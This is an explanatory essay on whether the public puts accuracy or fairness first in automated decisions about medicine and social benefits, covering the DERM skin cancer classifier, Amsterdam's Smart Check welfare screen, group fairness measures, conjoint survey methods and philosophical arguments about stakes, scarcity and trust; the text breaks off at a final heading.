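# Accuracy or fairness first? Public judgements of automated decisions in medicine and in social benefits

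## How automated decisions are made in medicine and social benefits, and how surveys ask about them

Hospitals, banks, courts and public agencies use computer models to help sort people's cases. Developers train a model on past cases whose outcome they know, and it then gives each new case a score or a label, such as "probably malignant" for a mole or "looks irregular" for a benefit claim. Every such model makes mistakes, and these often affect one social group more than another. Reducing the total number of mistakes is a different aim from spreading them evenly across groups, and researchers have been asking the public which should come first.

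A common reading of the results is that people want automated medical decisions to be as accurate as possible, even if one group is served worse than another. On this reading, they put fairness between groups first in decisions about social benefits, and would accept more mistakes overall to get it. Testing that claim requires specifying what "accurate" and "fair" mean, since each has several meanings, and what the systems do, since they decide less than the phrase "automated decision" suggests.

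### A skin cancer classifier and a benefits screen

The company Skin Analytics makes DERM, a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) for suspected skin cancer. NICE, which assesses treatments and devices for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, describes how it works. A family doctor refers a patient with a suspicious lesion, and staff photograph it with a smartphone and a special skin lens and upload the images. DERM then assigns the lesion to one of seven types, from melanoma to benign, choosing the most severe type if the lesion has features of several. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway with advice on what to watch for. If DERM labels it cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides what to do next. Hospitals may have a clinician check DERM's labels, but the system can also run without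 this check. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* records a conditional recommendation that the NHS may use DERM for three years while more evidence is collected.

Amsterdam built a similar screen for welfare applications, called Smart Check, and tried it on live cases in 2023. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model used 15 data points, such as housing, income, assets and earlier benefits, to label each application as worth investigating or not. An enforcement employee checked the label. If that employee agreed with it, a colleague investigated and gave advice, and a third employee, from another department, made the decision. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, whose journalists obtained the model's code and test results, reports that the model flagged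 any application with a risk score above 0.56. None of the 15 inputs stated gender or ethnic background, though the designers knew that some inputs could indirectly indicate them. A flag did not mean rejection, but investigators could demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit the home. The city shelved the system after the pilot.

The medical system comes closer to deciding alone. A benign label from DERM can end an urgent referral before a dermatologist has looked at the lesion, whereas in Amsterdam a person decided every application.

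Other benefits agencies have continued to use automated screening. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a classifier to assess the risk of fraud when new claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, ask for an advance on their first payment, according to its official record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. In a fairness assessment of the model, DWP counted 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024 to 2025. Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026) reports that the tool dates from 2021 and was still running in April 2026. By November DWP was testing another model that picks existing claims for review, while staff make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). In the United States, Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia are among the states that have paid for AI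 to flag problems in food-assistance cases, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*.

Medicine and social benefits are different domains, or areas of life in which people use such systems. The examples also differ in stakes, the amount of harm a wrong decision does to the person concerned. A missed melanoma can kill, while an unwarranted welfare investigation is stressful, and a wrongful refusal, which denies a benefit to someone entitled to it, can leave a household unable to pay the rent. Both systems judge one person's case at a time. A hospital that distributes donor organs makes a scarce allocation, in which giving to one person leaves less for others. A researcher who compares attitudes to cancer diagnosis with attitudes to welfare can easily mistake an effect of stakes or scarcity for an effect of domain.

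### Accuracy and the two kinds of error

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a system gets right. A positive prediction marks a case as having what the system is meant to detect, such as cancer or grounds for an investigation. A false positive is a case wrongly marked as having it, and a false negative is a case wrongly marked as lacking it.

A system can be highly accurate and still be useless. NICE reports that only 6% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer in the UK turn out to be skin cancer. A classifier that called all of these lesions harmless would be 94% accurate but miss every cancer.

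Medicine and benefits also differ in whom each error harms. In cancer screening, both errors harm the patient, and a false negative usually does more harm. In Smart Check, a false positive meant a needless investigation of an honest applicant, while the immediate cost of a false negative fell on the city's budget. If a benefits system looks for entitlement instead of irregularity, a wrongful refusal is a false negative, and that error harms the applicant. Comparing error rates across domains therefore requires knowing what "positive" means in each.

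### Four measures of fairness, and why they conflict

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 people in each of two groups for a disease. In group A 200 people have the disease, and in group B 100 do. The share of a group that has the disease is its base rate, which is 20% for group A and 10% for group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged (true positives, TP) | 180 | 90 |
| Ill and missed (false negatives, FN) | 20 | 10 |
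| Healthy and flagged (false positives, FP) | 180 | 90 |
| Healthy and cleared (true negatives, TN) | 620 | 810 |

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tested four definitions of fairness between groups against the judgements of ordinary people. Each asks for one quantity to be equal across groups:

- Demographic parity: the same share of each group receives the positive prediction, whatever the true outcomes. The share is (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + TN + FN), which is 36% in group A and 18% in group B.
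- Equal accuracy: (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) is the same. Here it is 80% and 90%.
- Equal false negative rates: among people who are ill, the system misses the same share, FN / (FN + TP). Here it is 10% in both groups.
- Equal false discovery rates: among people whom the system flags, the same share turn out to be healthy, FP / (FP + TP). Here it is 50% in both groups.

A group gap is a difference between two groups on any stated measure. This classifier has no gap on the last two measures, but it has gaps of 10 points in accuracy and 18 points in the share flagged.

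The classifier's designers could reach demographic parity by flagging more of group B, until 360 of its members carry a flag. At least 170 of the 180 extra flags would fall on healthy people, because only 10 people in group B are ill and still unflagged. Even if the new flags caught all 10, the false discovery rate in group B would rise to 72% and accuracy there would drop from 90% to 74%. Equal accuracy is easier to reach, but in an unattractive way. Flagging another 100 healthy people in group B would lower its accuracy to 80%, the same as group A's. This is levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. A perfect classifier would satisfy every measure on the list except demographic parity, since it would flag 20% of one group and 10% of the other.

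One further quantity matters, the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), or the share of healthy people whom the system flags. It is 22.5% in group A and 10% in group B. This is no accident of the chosen numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that ties the rates together. With p for the base rate, FPR, FNR and FDR for the false positive, false negative and false discovery rates, it can be written as

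FPR = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same false discovery and false negative rates but different base rates (p), their false positive rates must differ. An imperfect classifier therefore cannot equalise all three rates when base rates differ, which is known as the impossibility result. Any two can still be equalised together, and *Fairness Metrics* (2020) describes the pairing in the table, which equalises false discovery and false negative rates but leaves false positive rates unequal.

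The result grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Its makers said it was fair because Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended about equally often. The news site ProPublica said it was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend had been labelled high-risk more often than white defendants who did not reoffend. Both observations were correct. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable. Some scholars deny that the arithmetic reveals much about justice. Green and Hu, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, say it is "mistaking the map for the territory" to call the result an impossibility of fairness.

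Amsterdam faced the same conflict. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city's first model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. Among applicants who had done nothing to warrant investigation, it flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. By those measures it disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants. But among flagged applicants, 40% of the Dutch and 33% of the non-Dutch were wrongly flagged, so by that measure it disadvantaged Dutch applicants. The figures imply that about 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants warranted investigation. Those rates depend on caseworkers' verdicts, which the city admitted were open to subjective interpretation, so a "true rate" in a benefits system may contain some of the bias that the measures are supposed to detect.

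### When fairness costs accuracy, and when it does not

Closing a gap between groups often lowers accuracy. Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, give an example with twenty loan applicants. If a bank approves everyone whose estimated chance of repaying exceeds 0.55, it approves 83% of the reliable borrowers in the majority group but only 60% of those in a protected group, and 70% of its decisions are correct. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 for everyone raises the protected group's figure to 80% but reduces accuracy to 55%. Separate thresholds for the two groups would keep accuracy at 65%, but the bank would then be treating people differently because of their group. Mourali and colleagues use the term "equal treatment algorithm" for a more accurate system that ignores group membership,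 and "equal impact algorithm" for a less accurate one adjusted to close the gap.

It would be a mistake to conclude that accuracy and fairness are opposites. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, proved an equation that holds for any model that is calibrated overall, meaning that of all the people to whom it gives a 30% risk, 30% do turn out positive. For yes-or-no outcomes,

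net imbalance + net miscalibration = mean squared error × (group A's share of the positives − group A's share of the negatives).

Imbalance means that among people with the same true outcome, one group gets higher risk scores. Miscalibration means that among people with the same score, one group has the positive outcome more often. Both terms are weighted sums that give the most weight where there are many people from both groups. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 or 0). Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. A designer can move unfairness from one term on the left to the other, but the total stays fixed unless the prediction error changes.

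In the table's example, each flagged person is scored at 50% and each cleared person at about 2%, the actual shares of ill people in the two categories. The mean squared error is then 0.082. Group A makes up 67% of the ill and 47% of the healthy, a difference of 0.196, so the budget is about 0.016. Roughly four fifths of it comes from the extra false alarms among healthy members of group A. The rest comes from the higher share of ill people among cleared members of group A (3.1%, against 1.2% in the other group).

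Suppose better data let the designers halve every error count in the table. The budget falls by about a third, the accuracy gap shrinks from 10 points to 5, and the gap in false positive rates shrinks from 12.5 points to about 6. Accuracy rises in both groups, so better prediction has improved both accuracy and fairness. Elzayn and Goldin also ran standard fairness corrections on the COMPAS data. They found that these tended to reduce one kind of unfairness while increasing another, and to increase total unfairness when they reduced accuracy.

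The identity has limits. Its measure of error can diverge from the share of correct decisions. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in the sum, which does not help the people disadvantaged by each gap. For outcomes on a scale, such as an amount of money, the link between error and unfairness is looser. Still, the identity changes how one should read the surveys. Respondents who must pick accuracy or fairness are choosing between finished models, and their choice is little evidence of whether anyone should settle for those models.

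### How researchers elicit judgements

Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies of how people judge the fairness of algorithmic decisions. Twenty-three used data collected in the United States, and eleven dealt with criminal justice. The methods ranged from interviews to large experiments.

The simplest survey method is to have people rate a vignette, a short description of a decision. Researchers vary a detail at random and compare the ratings. In *Artificial fairness?*, an experiment on police decisions, participants rated a decision as no more biased when it involved an algorithm than when it involved only humans, but as less biased when it had turned out well. The outcome of a decision can evidently affect how fair people think it is. Respondents also do not have to choose between accuracy and fairness, because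 they can give both the highest rating.

Asking people to choose between algorithms removes that option. Srivastava and colleagues showed each participant ten imaginary people, with their true outcomes and the predictions of two algorithms, and asked which algorithm was more discriminatory. After up to 20 such choices, a statistical procedure identified the fairness measure that best fitted the participant's answers. The two algorithms were always equally accurate, so the researchers used a separate survey, with cases including skin cancer and flu, to study how much accuracy people would give up. Other researchers offer a fixed set of options. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), participants picked one of four mixes of bias and inaccuracy, such as high bias with no inaccuracy. Words like "high" and "slight" have no unit, so these answers cannot give an exchange rate,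 the number of points of accuracy a person would give up to close the group gap by one point.

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects their choices. Mourali and colleagues gave 1,975 American adults twelve cases each, in lending, insurance and healthcare. In every case, participants compared an equal treatment algorithm with an equal impact algorithm. The researchers varied the accuracy of each algorithm, the size of the gap between groups, which group lost out, the severity of a refusal and other details.

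Two statistics summarise the answers. A marginal mean is the share of the time that an option with a given feature is chosen, averaged over the other features. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) writes it as E[Y | X = l], the expected choice Y when feature X has level l. In Mourali and colleagues' data, people chose the equal impact algorithm 65% of the time when it lowered accuracy by 5 points, 56% when it lowered accuracy by 10 and 39% when it lowered accuracy by 20. An average marginal component effect, or AMCE, is the change in the probability that an option is chosen when one feature changes from a reference level to another, averaged over the other features (*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, 2026). Increasing the accuracy loss from 5 to 20 points had an AMCE of −25 percentage points.

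Neither number measures the share of people who prefer a feature. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2022), in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, stress that an AMCE combines how many people favour a feature with how strongly they favour it. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents choose an option 5 percentage points more often when it has a feature, and the other 40 choose it 50 points less often. The AMCE is −17 points, even though a majority likes the feature. Estimating the share of people who prefer it would take far more answers per person than a typical conjoint collects.

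*Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) shows that differences in AMCEs between groups of respondents can change size and even sign with the choice of reference level, and recommends comparing marginal means instead. The same caution applies to comparing domains. If support for equal impact fell from 40% to 30% in medicine and from 70% to 60% in benefits, the AMCEs would be identical even though support was 30 percentage points higher in benefits.

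Respondents may also misread the numbers. Mourali and colleagues doubted that their participants had understood what "20% more likely to be misclassified" meant in practice, so they ran a second experiment, on loans only. It used counts of people instead of bare percentages, and participants had to pass a comprehension test.

Citizens' juries address misunderstanding more directly. Organisers recruit a small, varied group of residents, who hear evidence, question experts and deliberate before they answer. Jurors can ask what a flag leads to or reject both options, which survey respondents cannot do. But a few dozen people cannot represent a population precisely, and their conclusions may depend on which experts they heard. Amsterdam used a looser form of consultation for Smart Check. Its Participatieraad, a citizen council on work and income, gave input on the algorithm's design and use (Openresearch.amsterdam,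 *Slimme Check*, 2024). Such a council can identify the concerns of people who know the welfare system well, but it cannot show how many other residents share them.

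## Why people might weigh accuracy and fairness differently in the two settings

The claim that people put accuracy first in medicine and fairness first in benefits is too loose to test as it stands. One way to tighten it is to suppose that a person gives every system a score:

score = A − λ × G

A is accuracy and G is the gap between groups, both in percentage points. λ (lambda) is the most accuracy, in points, that a person would give up to narrow the gap by one point. Someone with λ = 0 cares only about accuracy, while someone with λ = 2 would accept two more mistakes in every hundred cases to narrow the gap by one point. If a fairer system is 5 points less accurate but narrows the gap by 10 points, anyone whose λ is above 0.5 should prefer it. The popular claim is that λ is close to zero for a cancer classifier and much larger for a benefits system.

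The formula can favour a change that helps nobody. Levelling down the disease classifier described earlier would remove its 10-point gap but lower overall accuracy from 85% to 80%. Under the formula, anyone with λ above 0.5 should welcome this, even though it gives 100 people a false alarm. Many people who care about fairness would surely refuse. In *Needs-Based Justice*, the political philosopher David Miller finds a similar problem with the principle that people's unmet needs should end up as equal as possible. If two people need the same operation and only one can have it, following the principle may mean treating neither. A person's λ therefore means little unless we know whether closing the gap helps the group that was doing worse.

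Why use a weighted sum at all? Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, gives an argument for it. Each measure of accuracy or fairness first gets a utility function, which records how good each value of that measure is in the eyes of the person doing the scoring. Kinney then imagines a panel of judges, each of whom cares about one measure and nothing else. The judges compare two lotteries over how a system might turn out. Kinney's condition is that if every judge is indifferent between the lotteries, the overall score must rate them equally too. Given that condition, a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 yields

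overall score = α + Σ wₘ × uₘ

where α is a constant, uₘ is the utility of measure m, and wₘ is the weight on it.

The sum is linear in the utilities, but the utilities need not be linear in accuracy or in the gap. Suppose a person's dislike of a gap of G points is G²/20, and each point of accuracy is always worth 1. That person's exchange rate is then G/10, which is 0.2 for a gap of 2 points and 2 for a gap of 20. A researcher who asked about a 2-point gap in cancer diagnosis and a 20-point gap in benefits would find an exchange rate ten times higher in benefits, even though the person applies the same rule to both.

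Kinney's condition is open to dispute. Suppose one coin toss will produce a system that is either both accurate and fair or neither, and another will produce one that is either accurate but unfair or fair but inaccurate. Each judge cares about only one measure and sees the same even odds in both tosses, so the condition requires the overall score to rate them equally. A cautious health minister could still prefer the second toss, because it cannot produce a system that is bad in both respects. Kinney discusses a related objection from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, who think that what matters is how people fare once the uncertainty is over. He accepts that this objection has force when the utilities belong to real people, but replies that the judges on his panel are fictional and cannot be wronged. That reply does not address the minister, who is one person who dislikes double failure.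 Kinney does allow utilities that depend on several measures at once. These would accommodate the minister's preference, but a sum of such utilities can take almost any shape, so the theorem would no longer rule out much.

Kinney leaves the weights to moral and political debate, so his argument gives no reason to expect a high or low λ in any domain. It also concerns how a consistent person should score systems, and survey respondents may not score them that way.

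### Three ways the domain could matter

The domain could change people's overall support for the fairer system. Some people may dislike adjusting a medical model for the sake of a group, however much accuracy the adjustment loses or fairness it gains. In the formula, this dislike would subtract a constant from the fairer system's score in medicine but not in benefits. Fewer people would then choose that system in medicine at every level of accuracy loss, while λ stayed the same.

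A change in the exchange rate, λ, looks different in the data. λ is the weight a person gives to the gap divided by the weight they give to accuracy, so researchers can compare it across domains only if they vary both the gap and the loss of accuracy in each.

People could also keep the same λ but apply it to a different fairness measure in each setting. Someone with λ = 1 would score the disease classifier at 85, 75 or 67, depending on whether they measured fairness by the gap in false negative rates (none), in accuracy (10 points) or in the share flagged (18 points). A person who thinks about missed illness in a clinic and about shares of recipients in a welfare office could therefore seem to care more about fairness in the welfare office, even though their λ is the same in both.

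There are at least five arguments for expecting a difference of one of these kinds.

### Stakes

According to the argument from stakes, people should have a lower λ in medicine because a missed cancer does more harm than a wrong decision about benefits. Avoiding a mistake matters more when the mistake does more harm, but the importance of a gap between groups does not grow in the same proportion.

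Most of the weight rests on the claim about proportion. Let h be the harm of an average mistake, and let one point of accuracy be worth h. Closing the gap by one point may be valuable for two reasons. A gap concentrates harm on one group, and the value of undoing that, t × h, grows with the stakes. A gap may also be an insult to the group, whose size s is the same whether the mistake costs someone an afternoon or a life. Then

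λ = (t × h + s) / h = t + s/h.

With t = 0.5 and s = 1, raising h from 1 to 10 lowers λ from 1.5 to 0.6. But if someone objects to gaps only because of the harm they do, s is zero and λ stays at t however high the stakes are, so that person has no reason to care less about fairness in a cancer clinic than in a welfare office. For someone who finds it especially intolerable that one group dies more often, λ might rise with the stakes.

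It is also unclear whether high stakes favour accuracy as such, since a classifier that misses every melanoma can still be highly accurate when melanoma is rare. The stakes of melanoma are a reason to give extra weight to false negatives, and if these are more common in one group than another, more people in that group will die.

Miller describes an experiment in which Scott and Bornstein asked people to divide the same resources either in an emergency after a flood or in normal conditions. People gave more weight to need in the emergency. This hints that high stakes do not reduce concern about how resources are distributed, but the evidence is indirect because the participants were not choosing between algorithms or comparing social groups.

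Even if the argument works, it depends on the stakes of a decision, not on whether the decision is medical. Classifying mild acne has lower stakes than deciding to stop someone's housing support.

### Scarcity

One argument is that people should weigh fairness more heavily in benefits than in medicine because benefits are scarce. When one applicant gets a place on a training programme, another cannot have it, whereas a correct diagnosis takes nothing from anyone else. People who compete for a good have reason to compare what they get with what others get, and a group that loses out can complain that the winners gained at its expense. When nobody competes, as in diagnosis, making the system worse for one group does not help the other.

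The trouble is that many benefits are not scarce in the relevant sense. Elster, in *Local Justice*, examined how institutions hand out scarce goods and necessary burdens, from college places to army service. In a review of the book, Roth (1993) explains that Elster sorts these tasks into three kinds:

- Selection: the institution ranks people and gives the good to those at the top until it runs out.
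- Admission: the institution compares each person with a threshold and gives the good to everyone who passes.
- Placement: the institution matches people to units of a good that differ from one another.

A training programme with fifty places has to choose among its applicants. Most cash benefits go to every claimant who meets the rules, regardless of who else has applied, even though the budget is finite. Some diagnostic systems do create competition between patients. Every lesion that DERM flags, for example, takes up some of a dermatologist's time.

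Scarcity does change which rules make sense, as Elster's work on adoption agencies illustrates. The agencies turned away people over forty, single parents, working wives and low-income families. Strict criteria are one way to choose when many would-be parents compete for the most sought-after babies. But the agencies applied the same criteria to disabled and minority infants, for whom few parents came forward, and this made those infants even less likely to find a home. A uniform rule that may have been tolerable under competition harmed particular groups where there was none. This is nearly the reverse of the scarcity argument, in which gaps matter most when people compete.

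Accuracy still matters when resources are scarce. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, takes three principles from Elster and restates them in terms of each person's welfare before and after receiving the good. Suppose there is one place on a programme, and welfare runs from 0 to 100. The place would raise Ana from 10 to 20, Ben from 40 to 75 and Carla from 70 to 90. Ana has the greatest need, Ben would gain the most, and Carla would be best off afterwards, so each principle favours a different person. Whichever principle an agency adopts, it has to predict something about the applicants, and a poor prediction can give the place to the wrong person. But the agency has to choose a principle before accuracy has any meaning, because the principle determines who the right person is.

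There is some evidence on whether people compare shares when goods are scarce. Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, had online participants play pirates dividing treasure. Participants who saw everyone's shares were more likely to think their own was fair than those who saw only their own. Comparison evidently reassured them, whereas the scarcity argument would lead us to expect complaints. This does not refute the argument, because participants were judging their own shares of imaginary treasure divided among individuals, which is very different from allocating a programme between social groups.

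### The kind of claim

What justice requires may depend on what is being distributed. Miller associates this view with the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that goods have different meanings in a community, and that a good's meaning determines the proper reason for distributing it. According to the argument from the kind of claim, illness is the only proper ground for giving someone medical care, while benefits can be given on several grounds, including need, past contributions and legal entitlement. Fairness in medicine would then require only finding out who is ill. Fairness in benefits would also require people to decide how to balance the different grounds, which they cannot do just by assessing claims more accurately.

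Miller also distinguishes goods that are useful only to people who need them, such as medicines and wheelchairs, from goods that people want more of even when their needs are met, such as money, food and housing. The most efficient way to distribute the first kind is usually also the just way, because a wheelchair does the most good for someone who cannot walk. This suggests that there would be little conflict between accuracy and fairness in medicine and more in decisions about cash benefits.

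In practice, people also consider what recipients deserve when they allocate medicine, and scarcity seems to prompt this. In another part of Scott and Bornstein's research, people dividing medicine between recipients who had contributed unequally to a task gave some weight to contribution. Miller points out that this rewards some people with medicine they cannot use while others go without. People also give less weight to a need that someone has brought on themselves, most of all when resources are short. When there is enough for everyone, only people with conservative politics tend to withhold help for this reason, according to research by Skitka and Tetlock that Miller cites.

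The psychologist Morton Deutsch's account of fairness makes the contrast between the domains look even weaker. Psychologists of justice in the early 1970s worked mainly with equity theory, which holds that a fair reward is proportional to a person's contribution. Coleman (2018), in *Ten Major Scientific Contributions*, recounts that Deutsch found this too narrow. In a 1975 article, Deutsch added the principles of equality and need. He expected people to favor equity where they mainly want to be productive, equality where they want to maintain good relations, and need where they want to promote personal development and welfare. A hospital and a welfare office both exist to promote personal welfare, so on Deutsch's hypothesis people should apply the principle of need to both. A contributory pension would be different, since it partly repays what a worker has put in.

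The argument has a more basic gap. Need, desert and legal entitlement are facts about individuals, and none of them gives a reason to want equal outcomes between men and women, or between citizens and migrants. If benefits should go to people in need, that is a reason for the agency to identify need accurately.

The kind of claim a person has can explain which mistakes people mind. In *Principle, Policy, Procedure*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks how accurate a trial an accused person is entitled to. The most accurate trial possible, at any cost, seems too much to demand. But if the state set its rules of evidence purely by weighing costs and benefits for society, the accused would have no right to any particular level of accuracy. The same question arises for a claimant with a legal right to a benefit. She has a complaint if the agency wrongly refuses her, even if it is right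 about nearly everyone else, and a group that suffers more wrongful refusals gets less of what the law promises it. This is a reason to measure fairness by the gap in wrongful refusals between groups, but not a reason to change λ.

### Whether there is a truth to check

Measuring accuracy requires correct answers to compare predictions with. In Kinney's definitions, every accuracy measure depends on a "ground truth function" that supplies the real outcome. A biopsy can supply it for a suspicious mole, but for a benefits claim it depends on a rule that legislators chose and on how a caseworker applied it. If people doubt those answers, they have reason to care less about whether predictions match them, and so relatively more about fairness.

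The reasoning is hasty, because random mistakes in the answers do not have this effect. Suppose caseworkers get one case in ten wrong, with no pattern to their errors. A model that is truly right 90% of the time will agree with them in 82% of cases, and one that is right 80% of the time will agree in 74%, so the better model still scores higher. If anything, each point of measured accuracy matters more, since a measured difference of 8 points reflects a true difference of 10.

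Biased answers in the records cause a different problem. Suppose 100 people from one group are entitled to a benefit, and caseworkers wrongly refuse 20 of them. If accuracy is measured against the caseworkers' decisions, a model that copies them scores 100% on these people, while a model that correctly pays all 100 scores 80%, so the discriminatory model looks more accurate. Most fairness measures miss this because they rely on the same records, which show no wrongful refusals by the model that copies the caseworkers. Demographic parity does detect the missing payments, because it doesn't depend on what the caseworkers wrote down, but it also treats a real difference in entitlement between groups as unfair. A person who suspects bias in the records could sensibly accept that drawback in benefits but not in cancer diagnosis. Here again, the domain changes the choice of fairness measure but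 need not change λ.

The contrast between biopsies and chosen rules is also weaker than it looks. Legislators choose an income limit, but a payslip then shows whether a claimant is below it. Doctors also choose the reading at which blood pressure counts as high. Only some patients have a biopsy. Someone with a lesion that DERM labels benign may leave the urgent pathway without one, and if the label is wrong, the clinic may not find out for a long time. The argument applies best to discretionary decisions, such as whether an application "looks irregular", and some medical decisions are discretionary too.

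### Trust in the institution

Patients generally assume that a hospital wants them to get well, while claimants may suspect that a welfare office wants to save money. According to the argument from trust, people who believe an institution means well are content to let it reduce mistakes as best it can, but those who doubt its intentions want a safeguard they can see, and equal results between groups are easier for an outsider to see than the reasons behind individual decisions.

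People do take motives into account. Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, interviewed 652 Chicago residents in 1984 who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Seven considerations independently affected whether they thought the authorities had acted fairly, including how hard the authorities had tried to be fair, how honest they were, how good their decisions were and whether they were biased. What people meant by a fair procedure also varied with the situation. Earlier work that Tyler reviews found that people stress the suppression of bias in formal settings and ethical conduct in cooperative ones, but care about consistency and the quality of decisions in both. If a visit to the doctor is a cooperative setting and a benefits interview a formal one, these findings fit the popular claim about benefits fairly well, but fit less well with the idea that accuracy matters mainly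 in medicine.

Tyler's results also make it harder to attribute the difference between domains to distrust. If distrust were the cause, one would expect distrustful people to judge fairness differently from others. Tyler had expected people who thought the authorities treated citizens unequally to give more weight to bias when judging their own encounters. He found instead that the meaning of fairness depended on the type of encounter, not on the person. These encounters were with police officers and judges forty years ago, so the same may not hold for algorithms.

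Distrust does not even point clearly towards the fairer system. In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules that people use to judge procedures. As Bobocel and Gosse, in *Procedural Justice*, set them out, a fair procedure

- treats people consistently, and does so over time;
- keeps out self-interest and prejudice;
- relies on as much good information and informed opinion as possible, which Leventhal called accuracy;
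- allows people to have wrong decisions corrected;
- reflects the concerns of everyone affected;
- fits people's moral standards.

Leventhal expected people to weigh the rules differently depending on the context. His list of rules was largely speculative, but Bobocel and Gosse report that later research has supported it.

On this view, accuracy is part of fairness. Leventhal used "accuracy" to mean the quality of the information behind a decision, not the share of decisions that are correct, but someone who wants good information will usually hope for correct decisions too. So a respondent who chooses the more accurate of two algorithms may be choosing the one she thinks is fairer. A concern for consistency can lead to the same choice. Tyler notes that consistency was the main standard by which people judged procedures in four earlier studies. An equal treatment algorithm is more consistent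 than an equal impact algorithm with separate thresholds. A claimant who distrusts the welfare office may well prefer the single rule, believing that officials with bad intentions would find it harder to manipulate.

### Three cases that cross the line

Knowing whether a decision is medical is not enough to predict how people will weigh accuracy against fairness. Some decisions are hard to classify as medical or not, and others have features that are unusual for their domain.

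A clinic might use an automated system to predict which flu patients will become seriously ill. For most patients the stakes are far lower than with a suspected melanoma, although flu kills some frail and elderly people. If the clinic has enough nurses to telephone everyone the system flags, helping one patient takes nothing from another. Patients' claim to help rests on need, the outcome is known within weeks, and patients trust the institution. Flu therefore resembles cancer in almost everything except stakes. People who want accuracy in cancer diagnosis because mistakes are deadly should be more willing to give up some accuracy for fairness with flu. If they are not, something other than stakes explains their view of cancer.

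A medical assessment for disability benefit is harder to classify because it uses a medical judgement to decide a benefit payment. An assessor, perhaps with a model's help, judges how far a claimant can walk or how long she can concentrate, and the agency pays if the result falls below a legal threshold. Wrongful refusal can be ruinous, so the stakes argument favours accuracy. Scarcity is no reason to put fairness first, since everyone who meets the threshold qualifies. But pain and fatigue are difficult to verify, legislators chose the threshold, and the agency saves money when it refuses. The arguments about truth and trust therefore favour fairness, or at least a fairness measure that does not rely on the agency's own records. Respondents may also react to how the claimant became disabled, given the effect of personal responsibility that Miller describes, and may imagine a cause if the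 survey doesn't give one.

Several of the arguments for putting fairness first in social benefits do not apply to detecting benefit fraud. An investigation is a burden, so nobody can claim one on the basis of need. The relevant idea is desert. Investigations should fall on people who were dishonest and spare those who were honest, and both aims require accuracy. Whether someone concealed income is also more a question of fact than whether she is too ill to work. Accuracy may also encourage honesty. Das describes work on people who misreport their circumstances to get a better score, which found that checks after the fact can give them an incentive to tell the truth. A check can only do that if it tends to catch the people who lied.

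Other people suspect that an agency will look for fraud where it expects to find it, for instance among migrants, and then treat the cases it finds as proof that it was right. They should care most about false positives, meaning whether honest claimants in some groups are investigated more often than those in others. In decisions about who is entitled to a benefit, they would look instead at wrongful refusals, which the phrase "fairness in benefits" also covers.

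### What surveys should find

Each argument suggests an experiment in which researchers change one feature of a decision and leave the others alone.

| Explanation | What researchers should vary | What they should find if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The harm a mistake does, within each domain | λ falls as the harm grows, in benefits as well as in medicine |
| Scarcity | Whether there is enough for everyone who qualifies | λ rises when places are limited, in clinics as well as in welfare offices |
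| Kind of claim | Whether the decision turns on need, desert or legal entitlement | People switch between fairness measures, for example from wrongful refusals to false accusations |
| Checkable truth | Whether the correct answers come from a test or from officials who may be biased | Demographic parity gains support when the answers come from the officials |
| Trust | Which institution runs an otherwise identical assessment | Support for the fairer system differs at every accuracy cost, most of all among people who distrust one of the institutions |

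A survey that only compares cancer diagnosis with welfare applications cannot separate these explanations. A finding of no difference would also be hard to interpret, because in the cancer case high stakes might lower λ and horror at unequal death rates might raise it again.

The disability assessment allows a cleaner comparison. Researchers could describe the same examination, with the same error rates and payment, but tell half the respondents that a hospital carries it out and half that the benefits agency does. Any difference in how the two halves weighed accuracy and fairness would suggest that trust matters. Researchers could then name only the agency and vary whether the result decides a payment or a course of treatment, with equal harm from a mistake and no shortage of either. If people still weighed accuracy and fairness differently, the most likely reason would be the kind of claim.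 Their answers should then differ more in which gaps they object to than in how much accuracy they would give up to close them.

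## Evidence that people put accuracy first in diagnosis

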